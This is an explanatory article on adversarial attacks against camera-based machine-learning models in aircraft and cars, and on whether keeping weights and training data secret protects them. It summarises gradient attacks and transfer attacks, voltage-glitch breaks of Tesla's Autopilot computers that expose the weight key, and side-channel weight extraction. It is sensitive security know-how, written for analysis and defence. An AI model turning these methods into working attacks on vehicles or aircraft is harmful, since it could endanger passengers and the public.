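# Restricting access to models and training data as a security measure for safety-critical machine learning

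## How attackers make a machine-learning system fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a vehicle, an aircraft or a medical device. Makers now build parts of these systems with machine learning, in which a training program fits a model to examples that engineers have collected. Many studies have shown that an attacker can make such a model's output badly wrong by altering its input, sometimes by amounts too small for a person to notice. Many makers therefore keep the model and its training data secret, reasoning that an attacker who cannot study the model cannot work out which alteration will make it fail. Whether secrecy prevents these attacks depends on what an attacker needs to know to carry them out.

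### A camera model on a runway

The example used throughout comes from *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin's (2022) master's thesis at ETH Zürich. An aircraft on a runway carries one camera. A model uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset (up to 10 m either way) and its yaw, the angle between its nose and the runway's direction (up to 15° either way).

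Boeing and Airbus have run similar projects. Boeing's TaxiNet makes the same two estimates from a camera on the right wing and passes them to a steering controller. Boeing required the system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that Airbus collected video on 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020.

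A wrong position estimate causes harm only when a controller acts on it. If the model places a centred aircraft 3 m left of the centreline, the controller steers right and moves the aircraft off centre. If this continues long enough, the aircraft leaves the side of the runway, which is called a runway excursion. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats a runway excursion as the accident to avoid in this type of taxiing system.

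Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, showed in a flight simulator that small changes to images can make a neural network steer an aircraft off a taxiway. The small network steered a Cessna at 5 m/s using images shrunk to 8×16 grey pixels. In 400 undisturbed runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m off centre after 20 seconds. The researchers then changed every pixel in each image by no more than a fixed limit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They used a tool that analyses the network's internals to find the changes that shifted the steering most. With a limit of 0.027, their search found no way to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.028 the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps, and at 0.040 after 11.

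Random disturbances had much less effect than chosen ones. With disturbances limited to a size of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m, even when the researchers used the most harmful of 5,000 random ones for each image. Chosen disturbances of the same size drove it off the taxiway, but only when applied in the right order. Pushing left the whole time was too weak, so the search first turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. An attacker can make a controller's small errors build up over many images. The network was tiny, and the researchers added the disturbances directly to the shrunken image, which is easier than producing them on a real taxiway.

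In a vision-based landing system, a small error in locating the runway in the image can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated position. The model typically finds the runway's corners, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the position. Several kilometres out, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error of more than two pixels can then move the estimate by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

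Since these models output a quantity, someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Boeing's limit was 1.5 m, and Julian and colleagues used 10 m from the centreline. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), a paper on landing from Airbus, set the limit at 1,000 m for a system whose median error on unaltered images was already about 200 m. An attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the target fail, means little without that threshold.

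### Weights, gradients and small changes that add up

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine the model's output for any input.

The gradient is a list of how fast the model's error changes with each input value. The landing model of Valentin and colleagues takes colour images of 224×224 pixels with three values per pixel, so its gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each value an attacker could change. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them can compute every entry in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that engineers use for training.

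An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. Experimenters limit the alteration because an attacker could otherwise swap in a different picture. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, most often restricts how much any single pixel value may change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend the budget, the fast gradient sign method:

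x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, θ the weights and L the error; ∇ₓL is the gradient of the error with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, up or down, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error.

A linear model shows why this does so much damage. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score, w·x + b. An attacker lowers every pixel whose weight is positive by ε and raises every pixel whose weight is negative by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight, so together they lower it by ε times the sum of all the |w|.

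Take 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an average |w| of 0.01, and ε = 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The sum of the |w| is about 1,505, and the score falls by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. If the score were the aircraft's offset in metres, the estimate would have moved by more than half of its 10 m range while no pixel had visibly changed. (A pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way, so in practice the shift is somewhat smaller.)

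Random changes of the same size almost cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.015. That is nearly 400 times less than when an attacker uses the weights to choose the correct direction for each of the 150,528 pixel values. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so knowing the correct directions helps an attacker more on larger images.

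Conversely, the change per pixel that brings a score to zero is the size of the score divided by the sum of the |w|. In the example, a score of 3 needs a change of 0.002, half of one brightness level. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, uses the same argument to show that, in general, small adversarial changes exist where the score is small compared with the size of the weights.

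Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing the images by ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of this size but can still read the digit. The researchers also changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, classified a photograph, using ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image in that network's scaling.

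The explanation that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models is at best an approximation. Many networks are linear only in pieces, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's function bends more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The figure of 5.9 therefore helps explain why tiny changes add up, but it doesn't reliably predict how far a particular deep network's output will move.

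Because of those bends, a gradient computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, the repeated form of the attack, therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step exceeds the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. For each image, the runs ended at nearly the same error, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better, and the method has since become a standard test of robustness.

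Defenders can use the same attacks for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples, with their correct answers, so that it resists them. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Attackers can sometimes do better without gradients. Theau and Ducoffe rolled the camera and changed the contrast, as turbulence or sun glare might, rather than altering individual pixels. A gradient attack through their whole landing system did no better than random search when only the roll could vary, and worse when both could. With up to 10° of roll and moderate contrast changes, the gradient attack's median position error stalled near 500 m. Another search, which used only the system's outputs, passed 1,000 m within two seconds per image. Theau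 and Ducoffe attribute this to local peaks in the error, where a gradient method gets stuck. The number of settings probably matters too, because a few hundred trials cover the range of one or two settings quite well but almost none of the range of 150,528 settings. The weights are most useful to an attacker who can control many pixels separately.

### Three levels of access

Valentin sorts attacks by what the attacker can reach.

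In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and architecture (the layout of the network's calculation). The attacker can therefore compute exact gradients and test the attack on a private computer as often as needed before going near an aircraft. The remaining uncertainty is about conditions outside the model, such as whether an alteration still works with the actual camera, light and viewing angle.

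An attack made without access to the model's weights is called a black-box attack, and there are two kinds. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target model and uses its outputs to estimate the gradient. The crudest method is to change one pixel value slightly, note how the output changes, and repeat for every other pixel value. On the landing model's images, this would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step of the attack. Practical methods need far fewer. Estimating the gradient is easier when the model returns an offset in metres to several decimals, because the offset shifts a little with each change, whereas a bare label such as "runway" or "no runway" usually stays the same.

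At the last level, the attacker has no access to the model and must guess everything about it. The attacker usually trains a surrogate (a stand-in model for the same task), computes an adversarial example on it, and uses that example on the target. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, and the attacker cannot check beforehand whether it will work.

Withholding a model's weights makes attacks less effective but does not prevent them. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network to classify small photographs, then attacked it. Its accuracy was 46% under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box transfer attacks, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong when the attacker lacked the weights.

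Sources define "white-box" differently. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls partial knowledge "gray-box". *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), uses "white box" for an attacker with some information about the model or its training data. A maker's claim to have ruled out white-box attacks may therefore mean different things, depending on the definition. To compute the gradient, an attacker needs the model's weights and architecture, but not its training data.

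### What attackers know and what they can change

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, split the attacker's knowledge into four parts:

- the training data, here the runway images with their correct offsets and angles;
- the features, meaning the form in which the input reaches the model;
- the learning algorithm, including the type of model and the error measure that training minimises;
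- the weights that come out of training.

A model's weights are more useful to an attacker than its training data. The formula for the fast gradient sign method contains the weights but no training data, so an attacker who has copied a model from a device does not need the images it was trained on. An attacker who has the training data and the learning algorithm, but not the weights, can train a model of the same type, but training involves chance, so the new model will have different weights. It is a good surrogate for the original, but the attacker still has to rely on a transfer attack.

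Features are the hardest part of a camera system to hide. Demontis and colleagues assume that even a black-box attacker knows them, since for images they are the pixels. Preprocessing can make the features slightly harder to work out. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues took in 128 numbers, each the average of the 16 brightest pixels in one block of the picture, and an outsider would have to discover or guess that step.

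All four parts concern what an attacker can read, but some attackers can also make changes. Papernot and colleagues distinguish read access to the training data from write access. An attacker who can read the data can use it to build a surrogate, which leaves the target model unchanged. An attacker who can write to the data can poison it by adding or editing examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The same distinction applies to the model's weights, which an attacker can copy to compute gradients or, with write access, replace.

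An attacker can do harm with read access alone. NIST points out that attackers who can't modify anything may still need access to the data or the model to mount the stronger white-box attacks. Secrecy restricts only reading, however. A developer can publish its training images without letting anyone alter them, while a dataset kept secret may still contain images collected online, including some that an attacker put there.

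## The case for restricting access, and the six assumptions it rests on

### Valentin's argument

Valentin makes the case for secrecy while asking what a regulator should demand of a deep-learning system before certifying it. Engineers train a model to keep its average error low on images that they treat as independent draws from one source. An adversarial example is not such a draw, because somebody searched for it. Valentin argues that if the images the model sees in service also resemble independent draws, an adversarial example should almost never turn up by chance. Unfamiliar conditions can still make the model fail, but Valentin treats that as a separate problem with its own remedies. On this view, a maker has to worry about adversarial examples only if someone might attack the model.

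A maker can defend against a deliberate attacker by hardening the model or by withholding what the attacker needs for the search. Valentin argues that formal proofs of robustness cover too little, and that it is unclear how much empirical robustness a regulator could reasonably demand. Valentin would therefore exclude hardening from certification requirements, which leaves withholding as the remaining option.

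The maker should stop users from inspecting the model, because this rules out white-box attacks, which are generally the strongest kind. Other attacks combine queries with the training data, and the maker can weaken these by keeping some or all of the data private. Valentin thinks attacks that need only queries are very hard to prevent without severely restricting use of the model.

An attack on the model also requires physically changing either the hardware, such as the camera, or the objects the camera sees. Valentin considers certification nearly impossible once an attacker can access the hardware, since the attacker could also replace computer parts, rewrite the code or damage the machine.

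Valentin therefore recommends that, before deployment, the maker obscure the model well enough that an attacker cannot learn its weights in detail. The maker may also need to restrict the training data, and must keep attackers away from the sensor and the computers. In the thesis's closing chapter, Valentin more confidently advises preventing attacks by "simply prohibiting access to the model internals and the used data". Where a maker can't do that, Valentin regards adversarial attacks as a substantial risk.

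### The gap in the table

Valentin sums up the measures in a table, with the attacker's access in the rows and the route of the attack in the columns:

| Attacker's access | Changing the world | Changing the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Restrict inspection of the model | Restrict inspection of the model |
| Queries | Feasible | Restrict access to the sensor |
| No access to the model | Restrict the dataset | Restrict access to the sensor |

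"Feasible" here means that the attack can still be carried out. Valentin offers no restriction against someone who can query the model and then place an altered object, such as a false runway marking, in front of the camera.

That cell weakens the case for much of its column. Valentin assumes an attacker who has the device and can run the model on as many inputs as they like. If the maker hides the weights, this attacker can still query the model, which puts them one row down, in the cell marked "feasible". Hiding the dataset as well doesn't solve this, because in the table it is a measure against attackers who cannot query the model at all. The restrictions on reading can therefore make this attacker's attack through the scene slower or less reliable, but they can't rule it out.

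The argument assumes that the attacker has the device, but it also requires that no attacker can reach the hardware. Both can be true only if there are two devices. The attacker buys or borrows one unit to experiment on, then attacks a second unit, in service, by changing what its camera sees. Airport security can keep people away from the second unit, but the attacker can open the first and attach instruments to its circuit board for as long as they like. If both units carry the same weights, whatever the attacker reads out of the first works against the second. So the ban on inspecting the model has to hold against someone with full physical control of a copy. Some products are much easier to get than others. Anyone can buy a car with driver assistance, but few people can get hold of an aircraft landing aid.

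### Six assumptions

Secrecy can prevent attacks altogether, rather than just make them harder, only if six assumptions hold. Valentin argues for some of them and only implies others. Two conflict with statements in the thesis.

1. The attacker cannot read out the weights. Valentin asks for "a sufficient level of model obfuscation" but does not show that any level is sufficient against someone who has the device. The requirement is Valentin's, and the belief that a maker can meet it is implied.

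2. Without the weights, nobody can compute an effective attack. Valentin claims only that white-box attacks are generally the most powerful, and describes the weaker kinds at some length. The stronger claim is implied by the closing advice, which treats prohibiting access as prevention.

3. Without the training data, nobody can build a good surrogate. This is Valentin's reason for restricting the dataset, though the thesis speaks only of partial mitigation. The assumption fails if an attacker can make do with similar data from elsewhere.

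4. The maker can deny, limit or notice queries. Valentin supposes the opposite, an attacker with unlimited queries. The argument still needs this assumption, because nothing else would close the cell marked "feasible".

5. The sensors are out of the attacker's reach, and changing the scene achieves little. The first half is Valentin's. The second half contradicts the thesis, which cites attacks with altered objects that worked from different distances and angles. Valentin notes other researchers' doubts that such attacks matter for a moving camera, and concludes that makers must not ignore them.

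6. Only trusted people can change the training data or the model. Valentin mentions that someone with access to the hardware could modify the code, but says nothing in this argument about who supplies the training images. The assumption is implied, since it does no good to hide a model that an attacker has already altered.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If the first fails, the next three no longer matter, because an attacker with the weights needs no surrogate, training data or queries to the target. If the first holds, the attacker still needs only one other way to find a working input. The fifth could almost replace the first four. If nobody could touch the sensor or achieve anything by changing the scene, even an attacker who knew every weight could not get an adversarial example in front of the model, and the maker could publish the weights. The sixth is independent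 of the rest because it concerns write access, while the others concern read access or access to the input.

### How published guidance uses the measure

Guidance for industry has adopted the same reasoning. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) is a catalogue published by the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany for developers and auditors who check whether AI systems are trustworthy. It asks for documentation of the measures, such as encryption, that keep the training data and the trained model confidential during development and operation. It explains that confidentiality makes it harder to design white-box attacks, which could force the system to give a particular output. It adds that attacks in general usually succeed better the more precisely the attacker knows the model.

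The catalogue asks for both secrecy and hardening, whereas Valentin would base certification on secrecy and leave hardening optional. Poretschkin and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to weaknesses in the model, which they cover under reliability, and want security measures in addition to work on robustness. They also address some of the gaps in Valentin's argument. Under the catalogue, a maker must record who may view or change each kind of data, how often and for what reason. Signatures or checksums should reveal whether anyone has tampered with the training data or the weights. A maker who does not limit the number of queries has to justify that choice.

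The entry on confidentiality requires only documentation. A maker could satisfy it by describing an encryption scheme, without having anyone try to extract the weights from a finished device. For safety functions, the same catalogue requires a real-world test of the installed system before it goes into operation.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its work on web applications, also publishes a guide to AI security. Part of that guide, *Input threats*, recommends protecting a model from theft because many attacks are much easier for someone who knows its internals. OWASP's *Development-time threats* extends this protection to training data, source code, configuration and parameters during development, because a leak exposes confidential material and an attacker who reaches these files can manipulate the model's behaviour.

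MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, goes further in limiting what companies disclose. Its *ATLAS* (2020, last updated July 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, advises companies not to release the data, algorithms, architectures or saved models they use in production. The advice also covers material similar to what is in production, which makes sense if the worry is surrogates. *ATLAS* also suggests withholding researchers' names and the structure of departments, from which an outsider might infer the company's methods. By that standard, the published descriptions of Boeing's TaxiNet already disclose sensitive details, such as which wing carries the camera.

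MITRE also recommends encrypting models, limiting internal access to them and, where possible, running them in the cloud, since a model on a device in the field is easier to access. Cloud hosting suits an online service, but a landing aid has to keep working when its data link drops, so its weights have to be on board.

Both organisations offer measures for the cell that Valentin left open. A maker can require users to identify themselves, limit how many queries each user sends, watch for suspicious series of inputs, and return less detailed outputs. OWASP says that query limits slow attacks but do not prevent them, and gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which takes about a week at one query a minute.

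How far a maker can limit queries depends on the product. A model that reads a camera 30 times a second processes 10,000 images in under six minutes, and its maker can't set a lower limit without depriving the system of images it needs. OWASP makes exceptions for functions that must respond in real time, such as medical triage. It also accepts that a doctor may need to see how confident a diagnostic model is, even though the same number helps an attacker. Some medical devices naturally limit queries, because a scan is slow and someone has to be in the room.

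Neither OWASP nor MITRE claims that these limits stop a transfer attack. According to OWASP, such an attack needs no queries to the target, because the search takes place on the surrogate. OWASP therefore leaves query limits, monitoring of input series and vaguer outputs off its list of defences against transfer attacks. MITRE similarly warns, in its entry on query limits, that they may not help against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model.

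### Are the weights like a key?

The main objection to restricting access comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could safely fall into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret, and the correspondents had to be able to change it whenever they liked.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". They wrote that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, because outsiders can review an open mechanism without weakening it and because it is unrealistic to expect any widely distributed system to stay secret. Both reasons apply directly to a model in a mass-produced device.

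A defender of secrecy can answer that the weights are the key. The architecture and training method may be public, and the maker hides only a list of numbers. This answer depends on weights sharing the two properties that make a key useful: its owner can replace it after a leak, and a nearly correct guess is worthless.

The owner of a leaked key can replace it in seconds by generating a new random number, and the old key then no longer opens anything. Replacing leaked weights means training the model again and, in a certified system, perhaps testing it again. A model retrained on the same data also tends to make many of the same mistakes, so the leaked model is a good surrogate for its replacement. To get a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the old one's, the maker would need a different way of solving the task, which can't be produced just by generating a random number.

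Leaks also happen through ordinary mistakes, without anyone breaking encryption. MITRE records that the security company Trend Micro found more than 1,000 AI models in misconfigured online storage, where anyone could download them without a password.

Guessing separates the two even more clearly. Suppose an attacker has guessed 63% of the bits in a 128-bit key correctly but doesn't know which ones. The attacker can decrypt nothing, because a good cipher turns even a single wrong bit into gibberish. Now take the linear model from the runway example, in which an attacker who knew every weight could move the position estimate by 5.9 m with changes too small to see. Suppose that this attacker knows only the correct direction for a share p of the pixel values and gets the rest wrong. If all the weights are the same size, every wrong pixel cancels one right one, and the estimate moves by

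(2p − 1) × 5.9 m.

At p = 0.5 (pure guessing), the two halves cancel and only a small random shift remains. At p = 0.63, the estimate moves by about 1.5 m, which is a hundred times the random shift and as far as Boeing allowed its aircraft to stray from the centreline. At p = 0.75, it moves by nearly 3 m. A real network is not linear, so these distances are only illustrative, but the pattern explains why surrogates are useful. An attacker can do somewhat better than chance on a great many pixels, and that is enough without recovering the weights.

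Third, each answer a model gives reveals some information about its weights, whereas cryptographers design ciphers so that their outputs reveal nothing useful about the key. In all three respects, weights resemble a cipher's design more than its key, so a maker who relies on hiding them is relying on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle what the maker should do, because it assumes the system can remain secure in the open. Cryptographers know how to build ciphers that do, but nobody has an image model of comparable strength. Even the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong more often than right when the attacker had the weights. If its makers published them, they would lose the 18 points of accuracy by which it did better under transfer attacks than under white-box attacks, and gain only outside review. The sensible lesson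 from Kerckhoffs is to judge a system's safety as though the attacker had the weights, and to treat any protection from secrecy as a margin that may one day disappear.

### What delay is worth

Defenders of obscurity reply that no security measure is perfect, and that a measure is worth having if it makes an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Saltzer and Schroeder had some sympathy with this view. They discussed a further principle, the "work factor", which compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker, but they warned that this cost is often very hard to estimate. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

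The reply is strongest for an online service, where the provider can detect an attack in progress and respond. If an attack takes a week of queries, the delay gives the provider a week to notice the pattern and block the account.

Most of this is missing when the model is inside a product. An attacker who experiments on a purchased unit sends the maker no queries to monitor. According to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an attacker who has taken a copy of a model can prepare and check an attack offline, where it is hard to detect. The maker therefore doesn't know when the delay began or when it will run out. A delay of a week, or even a year, is short compared with the decades an aircraft may fly. And since every unit of a product usually carries the same weights, an attacker who extracts them once can use them against the whole fleet.

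Secrecy still deters some people, since those without the skill to open a device or the money to buy a spare one may give up or choose an easier target. Secrecy offers much less protection against states and well-funded criminal groups, which are the attackers most likely to target an aircraft. The value of the delay therefore depends on which attackers the maker expects. Valentin's attacker has a device and unlimited time to query it, and so has already overcome the expense and effort that deter most people.

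Sophisticated methods can also take more effort than attackers are willing to spend, which makes hiding the weights less useful. In an incident described by MITRE, the makers of fake login pages altered company logos by hand and got them past a model that detects brand imitation, though other parts of the detection system caught the pages. These attackers apparently didn't need gradients, and hiding the weights does not prevent this kind of trial and error.

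### How much access companies give

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether attackers in practice have the access that researchers assume. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. Just over half had models in production. About 9% worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, and about 16% in healthcare. The researchers asked what outsiders could reach:

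| | No access | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

(The rows do not add up to 100% because some people gave other answers or none.)

Most companies in the sample already keep their weights and data closed, as Valentin recommends, but many leave queries open. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, was to let outsiders only send queries and see the outputs, while 25.1% allowed no access at all. Grosse and colleagues calculated that only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% gave them the access needed for a black-box attack. The danger that remains in this sample is therefore mostly from black-box attacks, which Valentin's table lists as "feasible" in one case.

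About 37% of respondents allowed no queries, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% or so set no limit. Of the eleven black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues compared with these figures, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer than 100. A limit of 100 queries would therefore have stopped most of these methods as published. It would not have stopped a transfer attack, and Grosse and colleagues call for more work on transfer attacks in which the attacker knows neither the model nor the data.

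Closed training data often came partly from public sources. Among respondents who let no outsider see their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could collect that public material or plant something in it. Grosse and colleagues also point out that rough knowledge of the data may be enough, since someone attacking an image classifier needs suitable images, not the exact ones the company used.

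Companies seem to restrict access mainly for reasons other than defence against attacks. The researchers found no significant correlation between how much respondents knew about AI security and how much access their companies gave. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may explain the differences. A company that sells predictions has commercial reasons to hide its model whether or not anyone might attack it, and may never have asked whether the restriction would stop a determined attacker.

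The survey records only the access that companies knowingly grant, as their own staff report it, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be larger. This limitation matters a great deal for safety-critical products. An engineer at a carmaker, for example, could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to the weights, even though every car the company sells contains a copy of them.

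## Can the weights be kept secret in a device the attacker owns?

The first assumption behind Valentin's argument is that an attacker cannot read out the weights, even with a copy of the device and plenty of time. A driver-assistance computer uses its weights to process every camera image, so they must exist in usable form somewhere in the chip, and the maker can only try to stop the owner from reading them there. Published attacks suggest that such protection can slow a skilled owner considerably, but that a maker should not rely on it for the life of a product.

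### How makers lock a device

Verified start-up, or secure boot, prevents a device from running software that its maker has not approved. The maker signs each program with a private key. When the device starts, a small program built into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. If the owner installs a program to copy the weights to a memory card, that program should fail to start.

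Encrypted storage protects the weights from an owner who removes the memory chip and reads it on another machine. The key stays in the processor, so the contents look like random data anywhere else. But a running device decrypts its own storage automatically, so encryption does little against someone who has bypassed verified start-up and can run programs on the device.

A device maker can encrypt the stored weights under a separate key and allow only a dedicated part of the chip to decrypt them, into memory that the main processor cannot read. An attacker who controls the operating system would still see only encrypted weights.

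A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's owner. It can run a whole program in isolation, which hides the model's calculations as well as its weights. But *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the protected memory in phones and similar devices is often too small for a whole model. The device then has to load the model in slices, and it loses time moving and decrypting each one. The device usually can't use its graphics processor (GPU) either, which slows the model further.

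In their measurements, running everything inside the trusted environment took eight to nine times as long as their own scheme, which took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. Full protection therefore takes roughly 22 to 43 times as long as no protection. A driver-assistance model that normally needs 10 milliseconds per image would need 0.22 to 0.43 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels about 7 to 13 metres. Newer server processors have much more protected memory, but Mao and colleagues note that most of this technology has not reached consumer hardware.

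### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Tesla's driver-assistance computer, Autopilot, has several of these protections, and researchers have tested them in public. Keysight (2024), a company that sells test equipment, describes the version called Hardware 3, which has a security system that controls start-up and verifies the signature on all the software loaded after it. In December 2023 a group from the Technical University of Berlin explained at the annual congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, how they had taken full control of the computer anyway. They could extract any code or user data, along with several cryptographic keys. One was a key unique to each computer, which it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. (The group also wanted access because the same protections keep outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain crashes.)

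They got in with a voltage fault, a very brief drop in the processor's supply voltage. If the drop is too short, nothing happens, and if it is too long, the system resets. In between, the processor may get a single step wrong and keep running. Christian Werling, one of the researchers, described the effect after the group used the same method to break into Tesla's entertainment computer: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code" (Engadget, *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*). If the failed step is the one that checks a signature, the device starts software that Tesla never approved. That software can then approve everything that comes after it, because each program in the chain relies on the one before. The attack can work even if the cryptography is flawless, because the fault disrupts the processor that applies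 it.

Members of the group later attacked Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. The slides of that talk, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, show how weight encryption is meant to work:

1. The car's computer downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form.
2. Tesla's servers also send the key to the weights. They encrypt this key for the particular computer and sign the message.
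3. A safety co-processor, separate from the main processor, checks the signature and decrypts the key.
4. When Autopilot needs the model, the chip decrypts the weights inside secure memory that belongs to its neural-network accelerator. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

The researchers found that the attack on Hardware 3 worked on the new computer with few changes, and that Tesla had added no new defences against it. In 60,083 attempts on one chip, the fault succeeded 292 times, or about once in 206 attempts. The researchers could make about 33 attempts a second, so the fault succeeded roughly every six seconds and the whole test took half an hour. If attempts are independent, the chance of going a minute without a success is less than one in 10,000. A device that locked itself after ten failures would usually stop an attack that succeeds this rarely. Other chips may be easier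 or harder to attack.

Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight encryption key among the secrets an attacker can extract. They also list the key that identifies the computer to Tesla and, with a question mark, the key that protects the flash storage. The chip's root key and another of its built-in keys seemed safe.

Step 3 exposes the weight key because the co-processor holds it decrypted in memory that its software can read. An attacker who has the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights on any computer, so the secure memory in step 4 no longer protects them. The researchers recommend handling keys in "key slots" wherever possible. A key slot is hardware storage that lets software use a key without reading it.

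Kühnapfel and colleagues conclude that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", and that it lets outsiders look for weaknesses such as adversarial examples. They do not report publishing the weights or using them to compute an attack on a car. They expect third parties to find it harder to get such access for analysis in the future.

That will not help cars Tesla has already sold, because their owners keep the old chip. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* announced a talk in December 2025 on the Nvidia chip in Autopilot 2 and 2.5, which date from 2016 and 2017. The speaker had found a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up program and used it to run code with the highest privileges. A longer copy of the announcement on Calendify, an events site, adds that the exploit also works on Tesla's Autopilot hardware. The faulty program is in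 read-only memory, so no software update can correct it.

### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

An owner can also measure the chip from outside, without touching the software. Every processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. Cryptographers have used these signals since the 1990s to recover keys from smartcards, and the same statistical methods work on weights.

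The method exploits the fact that a chip cannot compute a long sum in one step. A typical filter in an image network multiplies nine weights by nine pixel values and adds up the products:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The chip computes this sum through partial sums, each adding only one or a few new weights. An attacker who knows the pixel values can guess the first weight, predict how the signal should vary across many images, and compare the prediction with the recordings. The guess that matches best is probably right, and the attacker moves on to the next weight. If each weight is an 8-bit number with 256 possible values, guessing all nine together would mean about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, but guessing them one at a time takes only 2,304 guesses.

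Potluri and Koushanfar, in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, argue that access to intermediate results makes hardware attacks far more powerful than attacks that use only a model's answers. They also point out that the evidence is limited, because almost two thirds of the work they surveyed concerned chips that do one calculation at a time. Commercial accelerators do many at once, and the signals from parallel calculations blur together.

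*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can also work on parallel chips. The researchers recovered weights from an image network on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers can build into products. Recording the signals took ten days on the Jetson Nano, and aligning the recordings took another day or two. On the Orin Nano, each stage took one day. After alignment, the researchers could extract a weight every five or six minutes.

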